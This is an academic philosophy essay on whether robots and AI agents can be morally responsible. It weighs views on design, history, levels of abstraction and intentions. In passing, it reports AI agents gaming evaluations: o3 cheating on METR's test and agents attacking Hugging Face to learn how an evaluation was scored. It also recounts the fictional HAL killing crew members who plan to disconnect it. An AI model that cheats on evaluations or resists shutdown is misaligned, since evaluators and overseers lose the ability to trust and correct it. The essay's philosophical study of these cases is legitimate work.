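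Hakli and Mäkelä say that the argument does not depend on a designer, because Mele's compulsion can come from something other than an agent. But babies are born with hunger, a dislike of pain and a need for company, and hardly anyone can shed these either. If starting values that can't be shed undermine responsibility whatever their source, they undermine human responsibility too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters, so they need to explain what is wrong with engineering that is not also wrong with evolution. The obvious answer is that engineering involves a designer, but they have already said that the argument doesn't need one.

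The other weak point is the robot's supposed inability to change. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a mercenary whose tyrannical father shaped his values, but who comes to regret the killing and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same. Yet they have already granted the robot the power the mercenary used, which is to reflect on its values and adopt better ones. A robot with that power might keep a few basic goals for life, as people do, while giving up many others. Hakli and Mäkelä present their argument as a diagnosis of the common intuition that robots are not moral agents, and it explains that intuition more convincingly than it proves it correct.

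### Who supplied the rules

Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, argues that a machine can deserve praise or blame only if neither its rules nor the mechanisms that supply them come entirely from humans outside it. A mechanism that supplies rules may itself have got its rules from another mechanism, and so on. If every such chain leads back to an outside human in a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for it.

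A mousetrap fails Hew's test at the first step, because people designed and set it. The care robot that learned when to remind its patient fails at the next step, because its designers wrote the rule that set its stored values. Hew accepts that learning machines change their own behaviour, but he says that in every existing kind he considers, the part that makes the changes stays as a person wrote it. He says the same of programs that evolve, since a person specifies how candidates multiply and which ones survive.

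For Hew, a longer chain of machines doesn't change who is responsible either. Suppose a person builds a machine that builds another, and so on for a thousand generations, until the last machine makes a mousetrap. An ordinary mousetrap can't be responsible for anything, so the person who started the chain is still fully responsible. The only possible exception is a chain that loops back on itself, as when one program writes the rules of a second, which then rewrites the first until nothing of the original remains. Hew did not call this impossible, but he considered it beyond any technology foreseeable at the time.

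His treatment of human beings is less satisfactory. He says that an adult in her right mind is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so her chain leads back to her and not to an outsider. But he does not explain how a child becomes a supplier. If revising her rules with a brain she did not make is enough, a learning robot could qualify too. If she must also supply the mechanism that does the revising, she has not done so. The condition would then not exclude her, but only because evolution, which supplied the mechanism, is not a human being. For the same reason, it would not exclude a robot built by aliens. Changing "humans" to "agents" would exclude that robot, but it would not explain how a child becomes a supplier.

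### The view that only present capacities matter

Harry Frankfurt thought this history was irrelevant. He held that people are responsible for an act if they identify with the motives behind it, however they came to do so. Gudmunsen quotes him as saying that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Frankfurt accepted that a manipulator could create a morally free agent. On this view, a robot with every capacity that Hakli and Mäkelä grant would be responsible from the moment engineers switched it on. Gary Watson defends a similar view by asking what difference a designer's purpose could make to an agent's control if natural causes would have determined the act just as fully.

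This hard-line reply has an unwelcome consequence. De Marco and Cyr retell Mele's story of Sally, one of the kindest people alive. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty. Sally wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. Frankfurt has to say that she is responsible for the killing, but many people think that Chuck is responsible for his murders and Sally is not.

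Perhaps people excuse Sally only because they are so angry with the psychologists. A variant tests this by replacing the psychologists with a freak electromagnetic storm, which changes a woman called Natalie in the same way. Anyone who also excuses Natalie cannot be reacting to a manipulator. Excusing her counts against Frankfurt's view, but also against the argument from programming, because no other agent chose her values. Sally and Natalie also both had values of their own and lost them overnight, whereas a new robot has no earlier values to lose.

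The philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks this difference matters. According to Gudmunsen, Fischer excuses the Plum whose reasoning neuroscientists control with a button, but not the Plum they programmed at the start of his life, whose way of reasoning may still be his own. Mele thinks compatibilists should likewise hold Ernie responsible. This is consistent with his view of the devil's creature, because the creature cannot change the values the devil gave it, while Ernie has excellent self-control and nothing in the story stops him from changing his values.

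Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines*, argues that an android's responsibility depends on whether its programming overrides its thoughts. In the paper's examples, Bert is strongly programmed to be selfish. Whenever he is about to have an unselfish thought that might take hold, the programming stops him. Cathy is weakly programmed. Someone arranged her brain early in life to resemble the young brain of a person who later became selfish, then left her to develop, so a kind friend might still have changed her. Bert is not responsible for his selfishness, but Cathy is, because her programming gave her a starting character without overriding her later thoughts. An android like Cathy could therefore be responsible if it met the usual compatibilist conditions.

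Matheson suspects that people who excuse Cathy are secretly imagining a soul that her programming suppresses. That seems unfair, because someone who doesn't believe in souls could still object that the programmers had no right to choose Cathy's character. This objection shows that the programmers wronged Cathy, but someone who has been wronged can still act wrongly.

Michael McKenna reversed Pereboom's argument. He starts with Plum in ordinary life, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If none of the steps between the cases makes a relevant difference, that person should also keep an open mind about the Plum manipulated with a button. Pereboom's steps work equally well in both directions, so they cannot show which case to start from. McKenna also offered a compromise. Victims of manipulation may be fully responsible for what they do afterwards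 but responsible for fewer things, because they played no part in becoming the sort of people they now are. On this view, we would blame a care robot for withholding the drug but not for caring so much about money.

It still sounds absurd for the company that built the robot to blame it. Patrick Todd raised a similar puzzle about God blaming a man for a crime God had planned. Todd thinks the best explanation of why this seems wrong is that the man is not responsible, but critics answer that God is too involved in the crime to have standing to blame him. If the critics are right, a company's lack of standing to blame its robot does not make the robot innocent, and the patient could still have a complaint against both the company and the robot.

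### Parents and programmers

One objection to Sullins's comparison of programmers to parents is that parents do not specify a child in as much detail as programmers specify a robot. The comparison alone cannot answer this objection. Pereboom imagines a community that trains a man named Plum so rigorously that it fixes his character. His example makes upbringing similar to programming by stipulation, but few real families have that much control.

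Suppose a couple choose every gene that affects their daughter's temperament so that she will be fiercely competitive. At thirty, she steals a colleague's research to win a prize. She understands why stealing is wrong, and she could have listened to the friends who warned her. Few people would accept "my parents chose my genes" as an excuse. If it is right to reject that excuse, detailed specification does not by itself remove responsibility. This weakens the objection that programmers specify robots in more detail than parents specify children. The objection keeps some force against a robot whose makers specified everything, because the daughter still has ordinary human needs and feelings that her parents did not choose.

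Frankfurt's view is a more complete answer to the objection than an appeal to learning. On his view, it does not matter that programmers specify robots while parents do not specify children. Learning only reduces this difference, and only in robots that learn things their makers did not settle in advance.

Gudmunsen, on the other hand, thinks the objection is sound, and explains why using Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a causal source. The causal source of an act is the earlier factor that the act depends on most reliably across different circumstances. When a woman decides to drive home, she usually gets home, and when she decides not to, she doesn't. If nothing earlier predicts the result as reliably, her decision is the causal source. Gudmunsen holds that an agent is not responsible for an act if the act's causal source is another agent's action.

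Ordinary parents pass this test. They decide to have a child, but random, cellular and evolutionary processes determine the child's genes, and no single thing the parents do controls most of what she does later. A child whom a cult indoctrinates from birth might be an exception. Designers usually fail the test, because a robot has no evolved nature to offset their choices. Even an engineer who wants to build an autonomous robot has to choose its sensors, body and ways of thinking, and each choice limits what the robot can do.

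Gudmunsen therefore rejects the claim that design always removes responsibility but thinks it usually does, including in systems built by conventional machine learning. Gudmunsen suggests avoiding this by letting artificial organisms evolve under pressures that no designer closely controls. Choosing a robot's desires at random might also work in principle, but someone would have to write the list of possible desires, and without a list the robot's desires might be too incoherent for it to act.

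Gudmunsen accepts an awkward consequence of the theory, which is that Beth would meet the condition on history if an electrical field, rather than the brainwashers, had happened to give her exactly the same mind and habits. The theory may also excuse fewer machines than Gudmunsen thinks. Diana would have built a different zygote if circumstances had been different, so her plan reliably leads to Ernie's act. OpenAI's engineers had no such plan for the attack on Hugging Face, and they would presumably have changed the training to prevent it. What the agents had worked out about the scoring may predict the attack more reliably than anything the engineers did. On this reading, a machine that goes wrong in ways its makers tried to prevent comes closer to passing the test than a machine that does what they wanted.

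### Two robots with the same dispositions

These views lead to different conclusions about an invented case. Two care robots would behave identically in every situation, including when a nurse argues with them. Both give little weight to complaints of pain from patients who complain often. A programmer set this weight in one robot last week. The other robot developed it over six years on hospital wards, where busy nurses approved whenever it ignored such patients. One night, each robot withholds medicine from a frequent complainer who is in agony.

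| View | Robot coded by hand | Robot trained for six years |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: only present capacities matter | Responsible if its capacities are good enough | The same |
| Mele: values must not be compelled | Excused if it cannot shed the weight | Excused if it cannot shed the weight and did not bring it about itself |
| Hew: rules must not come entirely from outside humans | Excused, because a programmer supplied the rule | Excused, unless it also rewrote the mechanism that trained it |
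| Gudmunsen: no other agent may be the causal source | Excused | Probably excused |

Although Mele's view is about history, it need not treat the two robots differently. Whether a robot can shed a value depends on its present psychology, which is the same in both. If both can shed the weight, neither is compelled. If neither can, the robot trained by six years of approval from nurses is no more responsible than the one programmed in an afternoon, since the nurses did to it what Plum's community did to him. It would be more responsible only if it had taken some part in its own training, as Chuck did when he set out to make himself cruel.

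Reflection alone is not enough either, since Beth's reflection endorsed whatever the brainwashers had put in. Gudmunsen discusses a similar worry from the philosopher Chomanski about artificial servants programmed to find their deepest fulfilment in serving people. Such a servant might examine its life carefully and approve of it every time, because its makers had settled the answer. For self-revision to count toward responsibility, the robot must be able to reach a conclusion that its makers did not arrange, and then act on it.

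Suppose the trained robot can do this, and after the bad night it compares its records with the patient's notes and finds that frequent complainers are in real pain as often as anyone else. It lowers its trust in the nurses' approval and starts taking the complaints seriously. It judged the evidence by standards its engineers gave it, but the mercenary who became a peace activist also used standards he did not invent. If revision counted only when the agent chose every standard it used, no human being would ever have revised a value. A robot could meet the weaker requirement that an agent be able to question any particular value in the light of its others.

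The robot coded by hand has the same dispositions, so after the same night and with the same records it would also revise the weight. On its first day it has no history, and a defender of Mele's view can reasonably excuse it for values it has not yet had a chance to examine. A year later, it may have tested those values, keeping some and dropping others. That a programmer originally wrote them is then a much weaker excuse.

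## Sullins's three conditions for a robot to be a moral agent

A robot that has tested the values its programmer wrote, and kept some of them, may have no excuse for what it does. But only moral agents need excuses, so lacking one doesn't show that the robot is a moral agent. A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze has no excuse either, and nobody thinks it did wrong. Sullins's parity reply removes one objection to calling a robot a moral agent, but he still has to say what would make it one, and he starts with guide dogs.

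### The guide dog and the hammer

When a man injures his neighbour with a hammer, people blame the man and not the hammer. Sullins calls this the user, tool and victim model, and he thinks it is too simple. His counterexample is the guide dog, which he counts as a technology. People praise both the dog and its trainer, and they describe their bonds with guide dogs in the same terms as healthy human relationships.

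Sullins wrote that no robot then in existence, or likely to exist soon, matched a guide dog's mental abilities, but that some robots already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer. An autonomous robot serves a user after programmers have shaped its behavior, much as a guide dog serves a handler after a trainer has trained it. The comparison shows at most that something people have shaped for a purpose can share the credit with them. It shows less if people praise the dog only as they might praise a good piece of equipment.

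Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that a guide dog can share moral responsibility but denies that a robot can:

1. A guide dog has dispositions that existed before people intervened, whereas a robot's behaviour comes entirely from human intervention.
2. People often take a nature independent of human influence as a sign of agency, free will and conscious choice, and so of responsibility.
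3. A being with no such nature is not morally responsible for anything.
4. Therefore, a guide dog can be morally responsible and a robot cannot.

As evidence for the first premise, Balogh points out that dogs of one breed behave alike even when they live in very different homes, while different breeds behave differently. This suggests that heredity matters, but not that a dog's nature is independent of people, because breeders produced many of those differences on purpose. A border collie herds sheep because shepherds kept breeding from dogs that did. Balogh's better point is that breeders and trainers start with biological material they did not make and can never wholly remove its original tendencies.

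Even so, an independent nature is not enough for responsibility, since a wasp has one and nobody thinks it does wrong when it stings. It is harder to say whether responsibility requires such a nature. Balogh considers the reply that natural selection "designed" dogs too, and answers that design removes responsibility only if the designer demonstrably had a will and specific intentions. With that answer, Balogh's objection becomes the argument about having a designer and faces the same difficulties. Balogh also argues that a robot learns only within conditions its programmers set, which is close to Hew's point.

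Balogh also worries about people using robots to escape blame. Someone could hijack a spouse's self-driving car, kill the spouse for the life insurance and say that the car did it. This excuse fails on Sullins's account, because a machine under somebody's temporary control isn't a moral agent. The worry is more serious when a company sells a dangerous autonomous robot and then blames the robot for the results.

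### Programmers, robots and persons

Sullins holds that the programmers of an autonomous robot are only "somewhat responsible" for what it does. He describes moral agency as part of a web of relations that also includes other machines and the people who build, sell and use the robot. Since the programmers are not the only possible moral agents, he concludes that the robot may be one too.

This step shows only that it is possible for the robot to share responsibility. If an earthquake that nobody could have foreseen brings down a bridge, its engineers are not wholly responsible for the deaths, but that does not make the bridge responsible for the rest. An owner or a regulator may be, or nobody. Sullins still needs a reason to assign some of the responsibility to the robot.

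Sullins also rejects the view that only persons can be moral agents. His three conditions do not include personhood, so a robot that met them would be a moral agent whether or not it was a person. The philosopher Bernhard Irrgang claimed that a morally responsible act needs a participant with personality or subjectivity, which he thought no robot could gain unless it was a cyborg, part machine and part living thing. Sullins considers this requirement too restrictive.

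Someone who agrees with Irrgang could add subjectivity as a fourth condition. Sullins resists such additions because nobody can prove conclusively that other people have such inner states, yet people still treat one another as responsible. He asks only that, at the level of the interaction, everyone involved have comparable intention and free will. His argument is a good reason not to demand more proof from robots than from people, but it does not show that moral agency is possible without an inner life.

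### The three conditions

Sullins asks whether a robot is significantly autonomous, whether its behaviour is intentional and whether it is in a position of responsibility. If the answer to all three questions is yes, at a reasonable level of abstraction, he counts the robot as a moral agent. He explains the conditions as follows:

- Autonomy: the machine is "not under the direct control of any other agent or user".
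- Intentionality: the machine's behaviour is so complex that observers have to use everyday psychology and speak of a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
- Responsibility: observers can make sense of the machine's behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

The first condition is easy to meet. Sullins says that bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses all have this kind of autonomy, but that it does not make them responsible. Similarly, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) predicts growing reliance on machines that make decisions without continuous human input but lack the agency that would make them morally responsible. Sullins adds that the better a machine is at achieving its goals, the more "effective autonomy" it has and the more agency people can ascribe to it. Taken literally, this would make a clumsy nurse less of an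 agent than a skilled one. Skill more plausibly affects what an agent can achieve, and therefore what others can reasonably expect of it.

Sullins's second condition is that observers can make sense of the robot's behaviour only by attributing to it an intention to do moral good or harm. This excludes cases where people speak of intentions without needing to. A driver may say that the car doesn't want to start, but a flat battery explains the problem better. In requiring that observers need to attribute intentions, Sullins comes close to Dennett's intentional stance. The condition also excludes behaviour that can only be understood through intentions but has no moral effect, as when a chess player can't follow a program's moves without supposing that it plans to trap the queen.

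The third condition is difficult to apply to wrongdoing. Suppose a care robot detects that a patient is in agony and carries on tidying the ward. We can explain this without assuming that the robot has a duty to the patient, because a robot with no duties would do the same. If every act had to reveal a sense of responsibility, robots could be moral agents only while they behaved well. Sullins should therefore apply the condition to a robot's conduct as a whole. A robot that usually checks on its patients, calls a doctor when something looks wrong and reports its own mistakes might meet the condition, and it could then be at fault for ignoring a patient one night.

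Sullins's wording of the third condition also varies. In one version, the robot must be in a position of responsibility. That depends on the job people give it, and even a baby monitor has such a position. In the abstract of the original publication, Sullins instead requires behaviour that shows an understanding of responsibility, which depends on the robot itself. His main example meets both versions, because the robot does a nurse's work and its programming is complex enough for it to understand its responsibility to the patient. He also requires the responsibility to be to another moral agent, which looks like a mistake, since nurses have duties to newborn babies, who are not moral agents.

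Sullins allows the intentions and beliefs to be merely apparent. The robot's "belief" that it has a duty to its patients could be just a program, as long as the program motivates the robot when it deals with moral problems. The robot doesn't need consciousness, a soul or a mind.

Sullins doesn't include learning in any of his three conditions, although learning seems to be what frees a machine from its programmers. His simplest example of autonomy is a robot vacuum cleaner, and he traces seemingly deliberate acts to "the complex interaction of the robot's programming and environment". A robot whose programmers wrote every line by hand could therefore qualify if the program were complex enough. Sullins could still be right even if, as Hew argues, people remain the source of a machine's rules when it learns. But his argument directly conflicts with Bringsjord's, because even a robot that is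 programmed in the plainest sense could be a moral agent.

### Levels of abstraction

Sullins took the idea of a level of abstraction from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* by Floridi and Sanders (2004). They call the features that an observer attends to "observables", and each has a range of possible values. A nurse might attend to whether a care robot comes when a patient calls and how long it takes, while the hospital's accountant might attend to its price and repair bills.

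Floridi and Sanders give three criteria for being an agent at a given level:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes its state.

The sense of autonomy used here is different from Sullins's engineering autonomy. A clock is autonomous in the sense used here because its hands move without anyone touching them. Adaptability is the criterion that Sullins leaves out.

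One of their examples is Menace, a machine that the AI researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the bead drawn for each move. After a draw, the operator replaces each drawn bead with two of the same colour, and after a win with four.

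Suppose a box holds two beads for each of three moves, so Menace has a 2 in 6 chance of playing the centre. If it plays the centre and wins, the box gets three more centre beads, and the chance next time is 5 in 9. If it loses, one centre bead is removed, and the chance falls to 1 in 5. Over many games, Menace stops making losing moves.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to its opponent and pick between moves, but cannot tell whether it learns. Someone who watches a long series of games, with the boxes hidden, sees its play change, so at this level it meets all three criteria. Someone who can also see the beads and the instructions finds that one fixed rule explains the improvement. At that level Menace is not adaptive, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders think the second of these levels suits most modern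 software, because its users cannot read the code.

They then define a moral agent as one that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two hospital carers through a camera, one human and one artificial. Both respond to their patients, act without prompting and adapt. One kills a patient and the other cures one. They argue that observers who cannot tell which carer is the machine should count both as moral agents. But the observers also cannot see whether the killer meant to kill, which most people would want to know before blaming anyone.

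Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to judge whether an agent is good or evil. A function T combines the observables into one number, and people choose a tolerance. The agent is good if T never exceeds the tolerance and evil if any of its actions takes T above it. Suppose patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 and the hospital aims for 2. Let T be the distance between a patient's score and 2, and let the tolerance be 3. A robot that allows a score of 4 stays within the tolerance (T = 2), but one that allows a score of 7 exceeds it (T = 5). This rule is severe because one bad night makes an agent evil even after years of good care. A limit on the proportion of failures would be more reasonable, and Floridi and Sanders suggest one for a program that filters email.

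Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave responsibility out of their definition of a moral agent. An agent is accountable for a good or bad result if it is the source of it. To be responsible as well, it must have had the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, but he did not know whom he was killing. A dog that finds a lost child is the source of something good, although the search is a game to the dog. Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. They would repair, isolate or delete a harmful one, much as antivirus software deals with an infected file.

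This is less than Sullins needs. On his view, a robot that meets all three conditions has moral responsibilities and rights, whereas a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense may be no more blameworthy than Menace. Most philosophers who ask whether robots can be moral agents, including Bringsjord, mean the responsible kind. If Sullins's robots are responsible, it must be because they meet his conditions on intentions and responsibility, not because they count as moral agents under the theory he builds on.

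### The user's level and the designer's level

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use levels of abstraction to argue against the claim that computers can be moral agents. They distinguish the level of a user, who sees only what a machine does, from that of its designer, who also sees the table that controls it. Such a table could list what the machine does next in each possible state. If the machine cannot modify its table, the designer sees a fixed program where the user sees an agent. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that this machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

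They also consider a machine that can modify its whole table, learn, and form intentions in a technical sense. They argue that its designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the machine meets the criteria of Floridi and Sanders. Sullins could accept this, because he also holds programmers partly responsible, and two parties can both be to blame for one harm. His view and theirs differ more sharply on the machine with a fixed table. It can operate without anyone's direct control, so it can meet his first condition. But from the designer's view it may not meet his second, because a designer who can read each action off a table does not have to mention intentions.

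If the user's level decided whether a robot is a moral agent, moral agency would depend on the user's ignorance. A company could make its robot a moral agent by keeping the code secret, and the robot would stop being one if the code leaked. A child may be able to explain a talking doll's crying only by supposing that the doll is sad, but that is no reason to think it is sad.

The most detailed level is no better as a general rule. As Sullins says, an observer at a low enough level sees only the mechanical operations of a human body and no agent. A complete description of a nurse's brain cells would not mention her promise to stay with a frightened patient, but the promise still explains why she stayed. Grodzinsky and colleagues would need to show a relevant difference between a table and a brain, beyond the fact that people can read the table.

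Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, give a practical reason to prefer a level at which the people behind the machine remain visible. They warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost because officials work with AI systems of disputed moral status. They argue that these arrangements result from choices about the design of the technology and the institution, and that a public office can avoid them by treating its AI systems as artefacts with no moral status and keeping clear human lines of accountability. This is sensible administrative advice, but it does not settle whether a machine is a moral agent, since an office could have good reasons to record only human decisions even if the machine were one.

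Floridi and Sanders think some levels are better than others, depending on how well the resulting descriptions serve their purpose, including how much they explain. For moral responsibility, a suitable level would include what the machine can recognise about the people it affects, whether it changes its conduct when given a reason, and what its designers arranged in advance. Talk of intentions deserves more weight if it still explains something after the observer has learned how the machine works. Talk of Menace's intentions fails this test, because the beads explain every move. Sullins suggests something similar when he says that a robot is a robust moral agent if it appears autonomous from many points of view.

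### Six cases

The table shows how the three conditions apply to five kinds of machine and a guide dog, as judged by an observer who knows roughly how each works but has not traced every step inside it.

| Case | Free from direct control? | Must observers speak of intentions to do good or harm? | Does its conduct make sense only if it has a responsibility? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Yes, it works out its own path | No, its cleaning routine explains what it does | No | Not a moral agent |
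| Remotely operated surgical robot | No, a surgeon guides it | No, the intentions are the surgeon's | No, the duty is the surgeon's | Not a moral agent |
| Guide dog | Yes, it can refuse an order to step into traffic | Yes, it seems to be trying to keep its handler safe | Doubtful, because training and affection may explain its care | Borderline |
| Driverless car | Yes, unless a remote operator takes over | No, it has goals such as reaching an address, but its driving rules explain why it avoids harm | No, its designers' duties explain why it gives way | Not a moral agent |
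| Sullins's imagined care robot | Yes | Yes, it acts for its patients' good | Yes, it understands its duty to them | Moral agent |
| Present AI agent | Yes, during long tasks | Often, though its aim may be neither good nor harmful | Not shown, because training may explain its considerate conduct | Not yet shown to be a moral agent |

The care robot passes because Sullins describes it as having what the conditions require. The simpler robot that learned whether to remind its patient fails the second condition, because its behaviour can be explained by a single stored number. Formosa and Ryan's car, which swerves towards the smaller group of pedestrians, would seem to be trying to save lives, but anyone who knew its counting rule could explain the swerve without assuming that it was.

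AI agents are the hardest machines to classify. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, observe that AI systems now negotiate, give advice and adapt to obstacles in ways that appear intentional, although they lack minds in any conventional sense. They argue that courts infer intent from conduct, or impute it, to allocate blame and manage risk, and that the law has never treated intent as a simple report on inner states. This fits Sullins's willingness to accept apparent intentions. But a court that finds intent in an AI system's conduct need not blame the system, and might use the finding to make a company pay.

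An agent's apparent aims also often fail to meet the second condition. OpenAI's o3 seemed to be aiming for a high score when it cheated in METR's test, but that is not an intention to do good or harm. Sullins would apply his questions about the attack on Hugging Face to the agents as a group. The group's apparent aim of learning how the evaluation worked explains the attack without our having to assume any sense of duty. But a single attack cannot show that the agents fail the third condition, because responsible people also break into things.

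Ordinary work would be a better test. Suppose an agent that manages prescriptions notices that two doctors have ordered drugs that are dangerous together, and alerts a pharmacist although nobody asked it to check. It acts as if it had a duty to the patient, but training that rewarded such warnings could also produce this behavior. Researchers could vary the case by using a danger unlike any in its training, or by letting the agent complete its assigned task only if it kept quiet. If it still protected the patient, and stopped warning people when the warnings could do no good, a habit of giving warnings would not explain its behavior well.

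### Moral agents "of a sort"

Sullins concludes that even the modest robots of his day were moral agents "of a sort", at some levels of abstraction but not all. Yet he says that the care robot he describes is "not something that is currently on offer" and that a less capable machine would not be a full moral agent. These claims are consistent only if "of a sort" means a status short of full moral agency, and he does not define that lesser status.

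Sullins could mean that a robot becomes more of a moral agent with each condition it meets. Parts of his text support this reading. Before introducing the third condition, he says that a machine has moral agency when its autonomous action causes moral good or harm, and later that a machine is a moral agent when its harmful or helpful acts seem deliberate. He also allows that future robots might exceed human beings in autonomy, clarity of intention and sense of responsibility. But he says that autonomy is not sufficient and that a robot must pass all three tests. On the gradual reading, a vacuum cleaner that tripped an old man on the stairs would have some moral agency, which is hard to believe.

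The phrase "levels of abstraction" suggests instead that modest robots are moral agents only from some points of view. That is true if one of them is that of a user who cannot see how the machine works, but then the claim is partly about the user. Such a robot would not deserve blame merely because someone understood it less well.

Sullins's view is easiest to defend if we distinguish accountability from responsibility. A modest robot is accountable, in that it can be the source of moral good or harm and people therefore have reason to find out what it did and correct it, but it isn't responsible. This reading fits Sullins's advice to treat robots in police work and warfare like guard dogs, whose owners take most of the blame. It also fits his answer to Arkin's complaint about assigning responsibility, where he expects that it will be some time before people meet machines they recognise as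 moral equals. On this reading, Bringsjord has no reason to deny that modest robots are agents "of a sort", because he can agree that PERI drops the ball.

Sullins also says that machines with only autonomy and intentionality deserve moral consideration, so people would need a good reason to destroy them or inhibit their actions. This claim treats the machines as moral patients, which doesn't follow from what they can do. A guide dog deserves consideration because it can suffer, whether or not it shares responsibility for its work. Sullins gives no comparable reason why switching off an autonomous robot would wrong it.

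## Whether a moral agent needs real intentions, feeling and moral understanding

Sullins's case depends most on his claim that a robot need only seem to have intentions and duties to be a moral agent. If observers can make sense of a care robot only by supposing that it means to help its patients, he does not ask whether it really does. If he is wrong about this, a robot could pass all his tests and still only imitate a moral agent. Critics think the robot would lack intentions of its own, or feeling, or any grasp of why it is wrong to hurt people.

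### HAL and the guilty mind

HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it. Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996) asks whether such a machine could be guilty of murder. Sullins cites the essay, which appeared in print as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), for the view that machines might one day be moral agents.

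In 1981 a robotic arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan crushed to death a repairman who had not shut it down properly. This was not murder, because murder requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. On the definition Dennett quotes, a guilty mind can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence, and does not require remorse or any other emotion. A murderer who feels nothing is just as guilty, and Dennett thinks that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could easily meet the requirement.

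Dennett thought that computers already had simple versions of purposes and beliefs. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their match. With its own king under attack, it took a stray pawn, a move its chief designer would never have dared consider. Dennett concluded that Deep Blue, not its designer, beat Kasparov, just as Kasparov's teachers did not win his games for him. This counts against Bringsjord's argument, since it credits a programmed machine with something its programmers could not have done.

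The credit is only for chess, however. A grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and people might blame her if she refused. Nobody could blame Deep Blue for winning such a game, because it had no information about anything outside the board. To be open to blame, it would need information about much more of the world, as well as what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires.

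Suppose a care robot has an ordinary belief, that a patient is exaggerating her pain. If it also believes that it tends to doubt patients who complain often, and wants to stop doing so, it has a belief about its beliefs and a desire about its habits, and it can correct itself. Dennett considers such higher-order intentionality necessary for moral responsibility, and he found little sign of it in Deep Blue. The program avoided searching the same line of play twice only because its designers had built in that policy. It could not notice a bad habit in its own play and change it.

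HAL seems to do better, since it says that it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before and that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. But such sentences alone are weak evidence, because today's chatbots can easily produce them after training on human writing, which contains many descriptions of people's suspicions. Dennett's requirement is about control, and to meet it a machine would have to detect its own errors and alter how it thinks.

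Dennett also required some understanding of human life, though only "a modicum", since people still blame men who are very bad at imagining themselves in a woman's position. He thought engineers would in practice have to give a machine this understanding through years of learning in a body, but he saw no reason in principle why they could not write the finished result by hand. He thought a machine with an invented past would have the same moral standing as one with the same capacities and a real past. He therefore sided with Frankfurt on whether an agent's history matters.

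He allowed that HAL might have had an excuse. It might have had a breakdown, been trained in a way that amounted to brainwashing, or killed in self-defence if nobody had told it that disconnection was reversible. These excuses, which people also make for human beings, make sense only for something that could otherwise have been guilty.

Dennett asks more of a moral agent than Sullins does. Sullins would accept a robot whose apparent beliefs were all about its patients, while Dennett would also want it to have beliefs about its own beliefs. Sullins also allows that a robot's beliefs may be "merely apparent", whereas Dennett holds that a system has beliefs, at least of a simple kind, if ascribing them to it reliably explains and predicts what it does.

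### Whether doubts about other minds help Sullins

Sullins defends his low standard by pointing out that nobody can prove that other human beings have intentions in the strongest sense. His reasoning seems to be this:

1. Nobody can prove that another human being has real intentions.
2. People are right to treat one another as moral agents anyway.
3. Therefore, people do not need proof of real intentions before they treat something as a moral agent.
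4. Therefore, a moral agent needs only apparent intentions.

The last step does not follow. A doctor cannot prove that a patient is in pain and rightly gives morphine without proof, but the patient needs it only if the pain is real. Similarly, people may have to judge intentions from appearances even if only real intentions make someone responsible.

We also have evidence besides behaviour that other people have intentions. A woman knows that she has intentions, and other people have brains like hers, grew up much as she did and learned to talk about intentions in the same way. A robot shares much less with her. Its makers may also have trained it to look considerate, which would make its behaviour weaker evidence of its intentions, just as a shop assistant's smiles are poor evidence that she likes the customers if she earns a bonus for each one.

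In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) admits that she cannot prove that an algorithm feels nothing, but points out that she cannot prove this about a rock either. She argues that we should credit a thing with a mind only if there is enough evidence that it has one, and she thinks there is not enough for algorithms.

Sullins's reply is effective against a critic who demands certainty from robots but not from people. It would be stronger if researchers looked inside a robot and found states that functioned as intentions, such as a stored plan to help a patient that guided its actions until she was comfortable, because the evidence would then go beyond appearances. A nurse must actually understand medicine, and Sullins himself seems to want more than appearances from his imagined care robot, since he says that its programming is complex enough for it to understand its role.

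### Johnson on borrowed intentions

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology at the University of Virginia, set out a stricter standard in 2006, the year of Sullins's paper. On the traditional account of action that Johnson, in *Computer systems*, adopts, an agent's internal mental state causes a bodily movement, which has an outward effect on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers meet most of this. An internal state can make a machine switch off a life-support system, and a patient can die as a result. She denies that the internal state is of the right kind:

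1. Behaviour is an action, open to moral judgement, only if the agent's own mental states cause it, and one of these must be an "intending to act" that comes from the agent's freedom.
2. A computer is directed at certain results only because designers built it that way and users set it to work.
3. Computers do not have mental states, and even if some of their states counted as mental, they would not include an intending to act that comes from freedom.
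4. Therefore, a computer can be part of a human action but can never be a moral agent by itself.

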